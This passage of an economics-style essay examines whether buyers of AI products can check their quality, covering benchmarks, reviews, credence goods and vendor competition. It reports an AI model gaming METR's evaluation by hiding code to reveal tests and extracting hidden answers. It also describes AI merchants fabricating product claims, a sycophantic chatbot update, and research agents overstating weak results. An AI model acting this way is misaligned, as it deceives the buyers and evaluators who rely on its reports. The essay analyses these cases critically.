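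The tasks also change. If the second version does her delivery schedules well, she may start asking it for market reports, where it makes as many errors as the first version did on the schedules. If it makes 20 errors and she has a 40% chance of spotting each one, she would miss 12 on average. If she gave the third version even harder work, and it also made 20 errors but she had a 10% chance of spotting each one, she would miss 18 on average.

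## The reply that progress is mostly in results buyers can check

The oven maker keeps missing errors partly because she starts using her tools for work she can't judge. An optimist can reply that most progress is in work buyers can check. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, such as code that has to pass tests, and buyers can usually check such work too. If so, each new generation of products competes more on results that buyers can see, and vendors gain less from flattery. In the rating model, either buyers check a larger share of what they get, or the better product's lead in quality grows too large for sway to overcome.

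### Why training favours work that a program can score

The reply starts with how developers train models. RLHF depends on people, who are slow and like flattery. For some tasks, a developer can use a program instead. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and the developer adjusts the model to make the methods behind the successful attempts more likely. A program that tests one script per second can score 1,000 versions in about 17 minutes. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about four working weeks. Flattery also doesn't affect the program's scores, so adding a friendly note to the top of a broken script doesn't help.

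The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score follows the real quality closely.
- The score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

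He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, similarly argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Both writers expect AI's abilities to be "jagged", far ahead of people at verifiable tasks and behind at others.

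*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a consultant's blog post, argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable if checking its solution is far easier than producing one. In its strongest form, the reply is that a buyer with a good test doesn't need to trust an AI product or understand how it works, because persuasive skill can't make a wrong answer pass the test.

Being able to check results protects buyers only if progress is concentrated in checkable work, developers' scores measure something close to what buyers want, and the checks keep working after developers start training models to pass them.

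### Whether progress is concentrated there

Scores on automatically tested work have risen fast. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks taken from real software projects, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Progress on open-ended work is harder to measure because no program can score it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert judges. The study took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

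The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and presented weak negative results as findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent with an older model built and shipped an iPhone app on its own.

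This supports the view that AI is better at checkable work, but it doesn't measure how fast AI is improving at either kind. The agents wrote better papers when the researchers let the model reason at length, so AI is improving at open-ended work too. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol used more realistic data but had most of the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

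A buyer without the reviewers' expertise might well have been impressed by the long literature review, the hundreds of experiments and the code that reproduced every result. The agents had also sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools. One recommended accepting early drafts while the others were far more critical, and both agents cited the favourable review in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents' final drafts contained many caveats. A buyer could therefore be misled about the value of such work without any dishonesty.

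#### When checked work is better than unchecked work

If AI improves fastest at work buyers can check, that work becomes a worse guide to the quality of the rest. Suppose a buyer can check half of a product's work, and both halves start at a quality of 5 out of 10. She checks the first half, assumes the second is just as good, and correctly rates the product 5. Then the half she can check improves to 9 while the other half stays at 5. The product's average quality is now 7, but she rates it 9.

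A rival with a quality of 8 on both halves would be the better product, but she would rate it lower. So the pattern that the reply relies on can create sway, unless the buyer knows that AI is much better at some tasks than others and judges each kind of work separately. This makes Barnes's worry about trust built on everyday questions more serious, because buyers build that trust on tasks where AI is unusually good.

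### What the developer scores and what the buyer wants

Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Anyone with the answer key can mark a maths competition, and anyone with a thorough set of tests can judge a program without reading it. Developers do this preparation for training, but it doesn't always help the buyer. A developer could train a research tool on countries with official counts of bakery ovens, scoring each answer against the count. The tool might also get better at estimating the Polish market. The oven maker would benefit but couldn't tell, because she has no count for Poland to check its estimate against.

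A result that a program can easily score may also be one the buyer doesn't want. Karpathy lists the time people spend watching videos among the things AI can learn quickly because they are verifiable. A vendor can count minutes, thumbs-ups and renewals as easily as passed tests, so the same reasoning predicts fast progress at increasing them. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for persuasion is an example. The training that improves checkable results is equally good at producing sway when the automatic score measures the buyer's approval.

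#### More code and fewer extra releases

Even in software, where automatic checks work best, easily counted results can differ greatly from the ones that matter. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

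| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge a change into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The researchers think the main reason is that people still have to review the code and launch the product. They couldn't measure quality directly, so the gap doesn't show that the extra code was bad. A 30% rise in releases is a large gain for the price of a subscription.

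They then looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. A growing share of the new apps never reached even a modest audience. Either many of these apps are poor or customers take time to find good ones, and the data don't show which.

A manager who judges a coding tool by commits will therefore greatly overestimate what it does for her business. Releases are a better measure, but they are infrequent. Suppose a developer makes three commits a week and releases a new version every two weeks. If the tool has the average effect, his commits over three months rise from 39 to about 109, an obvious change. His releases rise from 6 or 7 to 8 or 9. He could easily have had four in one quarter and nine in the next without any new tool, so his manager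 can learn almost nothing from a single quarter about whether the tool helped. The number of customers who use the software takes even longer to change, and depends on much besides the code.

### When a check is worth its cost

A buyer can also have a good check available and be right not to use it. The earlier rule, to check when the chance of an error (*p*) times the loss from it (*L*) exceeds the cost, assumed that a check always catches the error. Real checks miss some. If a check costs *k* and catches an error only with probability *q*, it pays when

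*pqL* > *k*

Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to write scripts that update its customer records. A bad script costs the firm €2,000 in lost orders if nobody catches it before it runs. An employee can check a script in an hour, for €60, and catches nine out of ten bad ones. The firm then replaces the tool with a newer one that makes fewer mistakes.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bad scripts per 100 | 10 | 3 |
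| Expected saving from checking one script | €180 | €54 |
| Cost of checking one script | €60 | €60 |
| Does the firm check? | Yes | No |
| Bad scripts per 100 that get through | 1 | 3 |
| Average cost of errors and checks per script | €80 | €60 |

The newer tool is better for the firm, and the firm is right to stop checking its scripts. But three times as many bad scripts now get through, and the firm no longer learns how good the tool is. The firm used to check every script and now checks none, although the scripts are as checkable as before.

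This makes it hard to choose between good products. Suppose a rival sells a tool that writes only 2 bad scripts per 100, which would save the firm another €20 per script. By the usual statistical standards, the firm would have to check about 4,000 scripts from each tool to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The checks would cost €480,000 and catch errors that would have cost €360,000, for a net cost of €120,000. The firm would recover that only by using the better tool for more than 6,000 further scripts. A firm that needs a few hundred scripts a year will have to choose on some other basis, such as which tool is more pleasant to use.

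Checking is much better value if the firm can pay for a check once and reuse it. Suppose a programmer charges €5,400 for a program that compares the customer records before and after each update and catches nine bad scripts out of ten. With the newer tool, the program saves €54 per script, so it pays for itself after 100 scripts. The firm can also use it to notice when the tool gets worse. The preparation that helps developers train models can also help buyers who give AI the same kind of task often enough. The consultant who wrote the 2024 post reports several recent projects that involved estimating whether a model's error rate was acceptable, so some buyers already pay for this.

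#### Checks that cover only part of the work

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives three examples of easy checks. A buyer can run a piece of code, have a program such as Lean check a mathematical proof, or click on a link to see whether the page exists. Each check answers a narrower question than the buyer's. The novice's script ran without errors while it deleted her customers. A link may lead to a real Polish trade report that gives a different number of ovens than the tool does. The post also suggests checking larger programs with many tests written by AI. If the same tool writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in each, so the buyer can't rely on those tests to check the result.

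Wei himself gives examples where checking takes longer than doing the work. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet invented in a minute would take years to test. The oven maker's thirty-page report is closer to the essay than to a sudoku, whose solution is quick to check.

Often nobody runs the check because nobody knows what to look for. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about AI alignment, predicts that close research into almost any item in its author's house, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator, would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Since he didn't notice the flaws when he bought the item, the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. This is one person's guess about his own house, and refrigerators do keep food cold, which is the main thing buyers check. But it describes the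 novice well, since she could easily have counted her customers before and after running the script if it had occurred to her that some might disappear.

### Whether checks hold up under pressure

A test may stop working once developers start optimizing for it. The best-documented cases are the coding benchmarks that vendors advertise and buyers use to compare products.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software, which experienced engineers screened for fairness in 2024. The model gets a description of a fault and the existing code, and hidden tests decide whether its repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, were flawed. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for example for not using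 a name that the description never mentioned. Others tested features that the description left out. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would have scored about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvements to show.

The auditors also found that every model they tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they had judged almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning drew on the software's published release notes to identify a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. A higher score could therefore come from a better memory of public code, which doesn't help a buyer with her own private code.

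OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound. The top score was 80.3%, so at least 7.7 percentage points of it must have come from broken tasks.

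Models can pass some broken tasks with an incomplete repair because the tests cover too little of the requested feature. This was true of 4.1% of tasks by the AI-assisted count and 9.4% by the engineers' count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

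The audits of both benchmarks show how much work it takes to find out whether a check is any good. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems in the older set, and five review each task that its filter flagged in the newer one. Few buyers could pay for that. The audits don't show that coding tools are worse than advertised, because most of the flaws in both benchmarks reject correct work and so make models look worse than they are. OpenAI also says that better models make such flaws easier to find, which supports the optimists' case, since AI can improve the checks as well as the work.

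#### When the model attacks the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

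The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use. The agents in Kirgis's experiment, which ran on a different company's model and had no automatic score to beat, didn't cheat significantly.

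A buyer who lets a coding agent see its tests has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the agent can write code that passes those tests and does little else. She can protect herself by keeping some tests where the agent can't reach them, as METR tried to do. But METR has specialists who read the model's attempts for signs of cheating, and it still couldn't settle on a number. A firm that only counts passed tests would probably get a number closer to METR's highest than its lowest.

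Training on automatic scores can still be useful, and Wen and colleagues did get better models by rewarding real correctness. But a score that measures real correctness is hard to build, and it gets harder as models get better at finding flaws in their tests. Greenblatt's unfinished conversion still passed its tests, so the same gap between scores and correctness can appear in ordinary work.

### How much AI use buyers can check

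How well checkable results protect buyers depends on what they use AI for. The most detailed figures, on consumer use of ChatGPT in 2025, come from a study by OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University (UNU), and a longer UNU article summarise the study. The last column is a rough judgement, not part of the study.

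| Kind of use | Share of messages | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | About 29% | Some results, often much later |
| Seeking information | 24%, up from 14% | Whether a source agrees, if she opens it |
| Writing | About a quarter | Tone and length at once, facts with effort |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Whether the code runs, and more with good tests |
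| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Very little, except when someone else reacts |

The figure for writing is the roughly 80% that Gizmodo gives for guidance, information and writing together, minus the other two shares. The checkable share is 4% if only programming counts, and just over half if information and writing count too. The true share is probably nearer 4%, because people who ask a chatbot for information to save time are unlikely to open its sources.

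Sorting the same messages by purpose shows a similar pattern. OpenAI counts 49% as "Asking", where people want advice or information, and 40% as "Doing", where they want the chatbot to produce something. Asking is growing, and users rate it highly. That may be because ChatGPT is an excellent adviser, or because people are most easily satisfied by answers they don't check. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

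Message counts are a poor measure of spending, though. A hobbyist's request for a recipe counts as much as a request from an engineer whose employer pays hundreds of dollars a month. Programming is one of the main uses of Claude, according to Anthropic's published data, and people who use AI for programming probably pay more on average. Coding agents have also spread quickly since the ChatGPT figures came out. The reply therefore probably applies to a larger share of spending than of conversations. This matters for market feedback because vendors care most about the customers who pay most.

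The reply is strongest for a buyer who gives AI the same kind of task many times and already has a standard for judging the results. It helps if the standard is out of the AI's reach and close to what she ultimately wants. A large software company with its own private tests is the clearest case. It can measure error rates across thousands of tasks, spot a tool that merely looks good and move its budget elsewhere. A firm that uses AI to transcribe its meetings can judge the results nearly as well without programming, because its staff remember who said what.

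The reply applies much less to someone who buys a single answer to an unfamiliar question, like the oven maker with Poland. Buyers like the office manager fall in between, because they can check the work but will sensibly stop when errors become rare. The same firm can also be able to check some purchases and not others. The software company that tests every line of code may ask the same AI whether to enter a new market, and be no better able to judge the answer than the oven maker.

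## The reply that reputation and reviews correct buyers' mistakes

The oven maker can't judge a report on Poland by herself, but other firms have bought market reports from the same vendor, and some of them entered the market they had asked about and learned how good the figures were. Journalists review AI products, researchers test them, and users complain in public when something goes wrong. An optimist can therefore accept that AI sways individual buyers and still expect the market to work, because buyers, critics and testers share what they learn over the years, and a product's reputation eventually comes close to its real worth.

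In the rating model, the reply depends on how many of these other people check.

### What ten thousand reviews can correct

Suppose one product has a quality of 7 and another a quality of 6, and that reviewers who don't check the worse product's results are swayed into rating it 1.5 points higher. Reviewers' scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the product, such as mood or generosity, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If nobody checks, the worse product's average will settle at 7.5 and the better one's at 7.

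The random differences matter less as reviews accumulate. An average of *n* reviews typically differs from its long-run value by about the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. With 10,000 reviews, the standard error is 2/100, or 0.02 points, much smaller than a gap of 0.5. The table shows the chance that the worse product gets the higher average.

| Reviews of each product | If no reviewer checks | If half the reviewers check |
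|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 39% |
| 100 | 96% | 19% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Having many reviews cancels out errors that differ from one reviewer to the next, but not an error the reviewers share. If nobody checks for a shared error, more reviews only make the wrong ranking more certain.

If a share *v* of reviewers check, the worse product's average rating is 6 + 1.5(1 − *v*), which falls below 7 only when *v* is more than a third. A third is a lot for a product like a market report, but reviewers aren't typical buyers. Suppose only 10% of buyers check, and they are five times as likely as the others to write a review, perhaps because they are angry. They then write 36% of the reviews, just over the third needed. But buyers who check could also be less likely to write reviews. A pleased buyer can leave five stars on the day the report arrives, while one who learns a year later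 that it was wrong may not bother to go back.

Reviews can also contain evidence. If one customer writes that a transcription tool drops the last minute of every recording, anyone else can confirm it in a few minutes, so one careful reviewer makes checking easy for everybody. This works best when the product does the same thing for all its customers. But nobody else received the oven maker's report. She may learn from a review by a firm that asked about Spain how reliable the tool usually is, but not whether Poland buys 4,000 ovens a year.

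### Why reputation works less well for credence goods

Reputation disciplines a seller by threatening its future sales. Suppose a seller saves *g* by doing a job badly, the customer finds out with probability *q*, and being found out costs the seller future business worth *V*. Doing the job well pays when

*qV* > *g*

For an experience good like the meeting transcriber, *q* is close to 1, so the prospect of losing a customer worth €100 deters a seller from cutting corners to save €20. For the contract tool, *q* might be 5%, and *V* would have to be more than €400 to deter a seller from doing the same. Public reviews raise *V*, because one angry customer can put off many others, but they don't raise *q* unless they teach customers what to look for.

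Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested reputation in an experiment with 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, a customer had a problem that needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, with equal probability. Only the seller learned which. A seller could provide the cheap treatment when the customer needed the expensive one, or provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. Customers saw their earnings after each round, so they knew when a treatment had failed, but when one worked, they didn't know which they had needed.

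The researchers varied whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation), choose among four sellers instead of being assigned one (competition), and verify which treatment they had received. They also varied whether the seller was liable, meaning she had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. The table shows what percentage of the possible gains from trade the participants achieved.

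| | Neither safeguard | Customers can verify treatment | Seller is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% |
| Both | 14% | 46% | 96% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. With neither safeguard, the gain from reputation was small enough to be due to chance. Customers who could recognise sellers bought 63% of the time instead of 45%, but sellers were no more likely to treat them properly. Customers who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one 56% of the time, compared with 53% without reputation. On average, customers would have earned more by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that letting sellers build a reputation may even hurt customers by making them too trusting.

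Reputation did better in earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues on experience goods. One explanation Dulleck and colleagues offer is that customers in those experiments always detected cheating, whereas in theirs some cheating went unnoticed. This fits the bottom row of the table, where reputation and competition together helped more when customers could verify what they had received, though still much less than liability did.

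Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. A buyer who happens to find a conscientious seller can do reasonably well. Reputation should help her find one, but in this experiment it mostly didn't.

"Reputation" in this experiment meant a customer's own memory of a seller. Customers couldn't read about each other's experiences, as the optimist expects buyers to do, and the researchers left open whether public information would help more. In another credence goods experiment, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) varied how much customers knew about sellers' past behaviour and found that more information doesn't necessarily reduce fraud. A record of past behaviour isn't much use if nobody could tell whether the behaviour was good.

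The results might suggest making AI vendors liable instead. That could work for the script that merges customer lists, since a court can count the missing customers. But Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability is hard to apply when nobody can measure the outcome or when it depends partly on the customer. If the oven maker sues over her poor sales in Poland, the vendor can argue that her salesman didn't work hard enough.

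### Star ratings and laboratory tests

Public reviews of ordinary products are a better test of the reply, because many of those products have also been tested in a laboratory. *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products. If two products in a category have different ratings, the one with more stars also tests better only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), a press release from the researchers' university. Ratings also failed to predict the resale prices of used products.

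Some of the errors were systematic. Among products that tested equally well, the more expensive ones and those from premium brands had higher ratings. More reviews can't remove a shared bias like this. Shoppers still relied heavily on the average rating, and just as heavily when it came from only a few reviews.

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, replied that the low correlation is unsurprising and questioned whether it matters. Some of the mismatch behind the 57% figure is probably harmless. If two air filters test almost equally well, choosing the worse one makes little difference, and users may care about noise or looks, which a laboratory score leaves out. The basic finding seems to hold up, since Köcher and Köcher's *Should We Reach for the Stars?* replicated it.

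The products may explain part of the result. The press release's examples include car seats, bike helmets, sunblock and smoke alarms. Most people who buy a bike helmet never find out how well it protects them, so their reviews can only describe the fit and the delivery. The result may therefore apply more to AI tools that give legal or market advice than to AI tools that transcribe meetings. None of the products were AI systems, though, and a chatbot user gets many more chances to catch a mistake than a smoke alarm owner.

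### Punishing sellers for complaints

A platform that hosts sellers could look at complaints instead of star ratings. Yang, Wang and colleagues simulated this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026), using AI merchants that wrote their own listings for products from real catalogues. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings. Any claim it added counted as fabricated if the catalogue didn't support it. Under competitive pressure, the merchants fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added, even when instructed to be honest. AI buyers preferred listings with invented features at least 80% of the time.

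The simulated platform had no record of which claims were true, only a complaint rate that combined complaints from misled buyers with mistaken ones from satisfied buyers. The researchers designed a penalty that ignores the normal level of mistaken complaints and lowers a merchant's rating for any complaints above it. The penalty is harsher for merchants with high ratings, because the simulation assumes that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint.

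The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to the merchants that fabricated. By itself, it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They fabricated less only after the researchers added a short note telling a merchant whose rating had fallen to reconsider whatever might have reduced its sales. When the note also stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated the most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Likewise, a commercial chatbot's reviews won't change the chatbot unless its developer acts on them.

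The simulation also shows where complaints stop working. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform tolerates a complaint rate up to half as high again, or 7.5%. A merchant can then fabricate without penalty up to the share

0.025 / (*p* − 0.05)

where *p* is the probability that a misled buyer complains. If 30% of misled buyers complain, the merchant can get away with inventing 10% of its added claims. If 8% complain, it can invent 83% of them, and if 7.5% or fewer do, it can invent them all. Misled buyers of a credence good rarely know that they have something to complain about, so *p* is low where buyers most need the protection. (The simulation's complaint rates are assumptions, and the researchers name live deployment as a next step.)

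### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of users correcting an AI product involves an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked good when tested alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

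OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new version. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in a small A/B test, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. Some of the expert testers who talked to it at length said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than a few experts' impressions and released the update.

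| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as intended, and late that night changes its standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
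| Tuesday 29 April | First public explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Second, longer explanation |

OpenAI says the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users quickly noticed the flattery, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) describes as over the top and obviously insincere. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. OpenAI credits "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", so public complaint may not have been the only reason it acted. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up.

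An optimist can reasonably count this as a success. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI withdrew a bad update four days after starting to release it, with no regulator or court involved. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions.

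But OpenAI released the worse version because ratings and usage, the feedback a market normally relies on, had favoured it. The mistake seems to have been corrected because people published examples of the chatbot's answers and others recognised the problem. A user who sees a chatbot call a stranger's silly business idea brilliant learns how little its praise of her own idea is worth. She can't make that comparison by rating only her own conversations, just as she can't see how a chatbot would judge the other side of a dispute if she asks it only about hers.

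The comparison also worked because the flattery was crude enough to mock. If the update had instead made ChatGPT a little less likely to mention weak points in people's plans, it might have done just as well in the A/B test, but an omitted warning would have given users nothing obvious to screenshot and share. Cheng and colleagues found that even a version from before the update was far more agreeable than human advisers, yet it caused no comparable outcry. The episode is good evidence that public complaint can get sudden, visible flattery removed from a popular product within days, but much weaker evidence that it can remove steady, less visible flattery.

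Everyone using the same chatbot may also have mattered. A small vendor's research tool has far fewer users to compare answers, and journalists are much less likely to write about it.

### Rankings by popular vote

Some websites, such as Chatbot Arena, collect users' judgements in a more organised way than star ratings do. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Voters compare answers to the same request without knowing which company made which, so a famous brand can't raise its score through its name. But voters who can't tell whether an answer is right still choose the one that seems right, so their votes are still biased towards long, confident or flattering answers.

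Vendors can also select for that bias. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version it had entered in the Arena, an experimental one tuned for conversation, ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked about thirtieth. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. A buyer who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have received a different model from the one that ranked second.

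*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before that release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result gets a flattering score even if all the versions are equally good. If each score misses the version's true level by about 10 points at random, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing the winner's score from a fresh set of votes would remove this error, but the company would still have found the version that voters like most, whatever their reasons.

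The operators disputed parts of that analysis. They have also added an adjustment, now part of the standard ranking, that estimates how much an answer's length and formatting affect votes and subtracts the effect. This is an improvement, since long and neatly formatted answers get votes that they may not deserve. But the site can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure, and the effect of a confident invented figure is hard to subtract because the figure looks the same as a correct one.

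### What independent testers add

Specialist testers can find mistakes that voters can't, because they know the right answers or can look at what the system did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on hard mathematical problems with known solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can do dangerous things such as break into computer networks, often before the models are released to the public. METR's timings of developers and Smyth and colleagues' records of which files agents had opened are similar measurements that a user can't easily make.

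In the crowd example, one good test could outweigh 10,000 reviews. The reviews rate the worse product 0.5 points higher, while an accurate test rates the better one 1 point higher. If the buyer averages the two, she chooses correctly as long as she gives the test more than a third of the weight. She may give it less, because the shoppers in de Langhe's study relied heavily on the average rating. Still, only a few people have to do the test well, while the reviews depend on thousands of people checking.

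Testers, however, mostly don't measure what the buyer needs to know. A model's score on hard mathematics or its skill at hacking is little guide to whether it invents figures for the Polish oven market. Testing how well a model sways people is also harder than testing its capability, because the tester needs people to persuade as well as a set of problems. Testers also depend on the companies whose models they test for early access and sometimes for money. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known set of problems, and had access to most of the problems, which Epoch did not make clear at first. That doesn't show that any score was wrong, but a buyer who relies on a tester also has to judge whether the tester is reliable.

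Buyers also have to hear about the test. Many people now ask an AI assistant what to buy or whom to hire, so the assistant's answer determines whose reputation reaches them. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked AI models to recommend local services in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas and compared the answers with public records.

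The restaurants that the models recommended had about three to five times as many online reviews as a typical restaurant, but their ratings were at most 0.11 stars higher, so they stood out much more for fame than for quality. The results were far better for nursing homes. A model that could search the web recommended homes that averaged 4.4 out of 5 stars in ratings based on government inspections and records, compared with 2.9 for all homes in those areas. More than a third of the sources it cited for nursing homes were government pages. Hospitals also have official star ratings, but only a tenth of the sources cited for them were government pages, and the recommended hospitals were about average.

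This is an association, and the researchers didn't trace what caused each recommendation. It suggests that official test results can reach buyers through AI if the results exist and the AI finds them before the marketing. Without web search, the same model often invented the providers it recommended. Only 11% of the doctors it named matched a real clinician in the right city, compared with 64% when it could search, and the invented names came with plausible street addresses. The audit didn't include software, so it doesn't show what happens when the oven maker asks a chatbot which research tool to buy. If the chatbot treats AI tools as it treats restaurants, it will probably recommend the one with the most reviews.

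## The reply that rival products keep vendors honest

A chatbot that recommends the best-known research tool won't warn the oven maker about that tool's mistakes, but a competing vendor might, since it could win her subscription by showing that the figure of 4,000 ovens includes ovens for home kitchens. A rival has more to gain from finding faults than a reviewer does. It can also keep up with the vendor it is checking, because its systems improve at about the same pace, even if the capability gap between the buyer and both vendors keeps widening.

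Buyers can also use one product to check another. The oven maker could give one vendor's report to another vendor's model and ask what is wrong with it. If either cross-checking or exposure by a rival works, sway (*s* in the rating model) can't grow very large before someone points it out. But a rival vendor has to profit from exposing sway, and cross-checking works only if the two models make different mistakes.

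### When vendors' interests add up to the buyer's

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed theory in favour of the reply. It proves that someone who consults several AI systems, all with the wrong aims, can do nearly as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system. One example is a doctor who uses tools built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. If every relevant drug company offers a tool, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out, and the average of the companies' interests matches the doctor's.

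To state the condition exactly, give each action the buyer could take a score for how good it would be for her, and another for how good it would be for each vendor. Do this for every circumstance she might be in. The condition is that some mix of the vendors' scores reproduces hers:

buyer's score ≈ *w*₁ × (vendor 1's score) + *w*₂ × (vendor 2's score) + … + a constant

The weights *w* can't be negative, and the two sides may differ by at most a small error *ε*. No single vendor's scores have to be close to the buyer's.

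The paper's example with two advisers is a trial in which the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer both know the truth. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal, though each gains more when the verdict is right.

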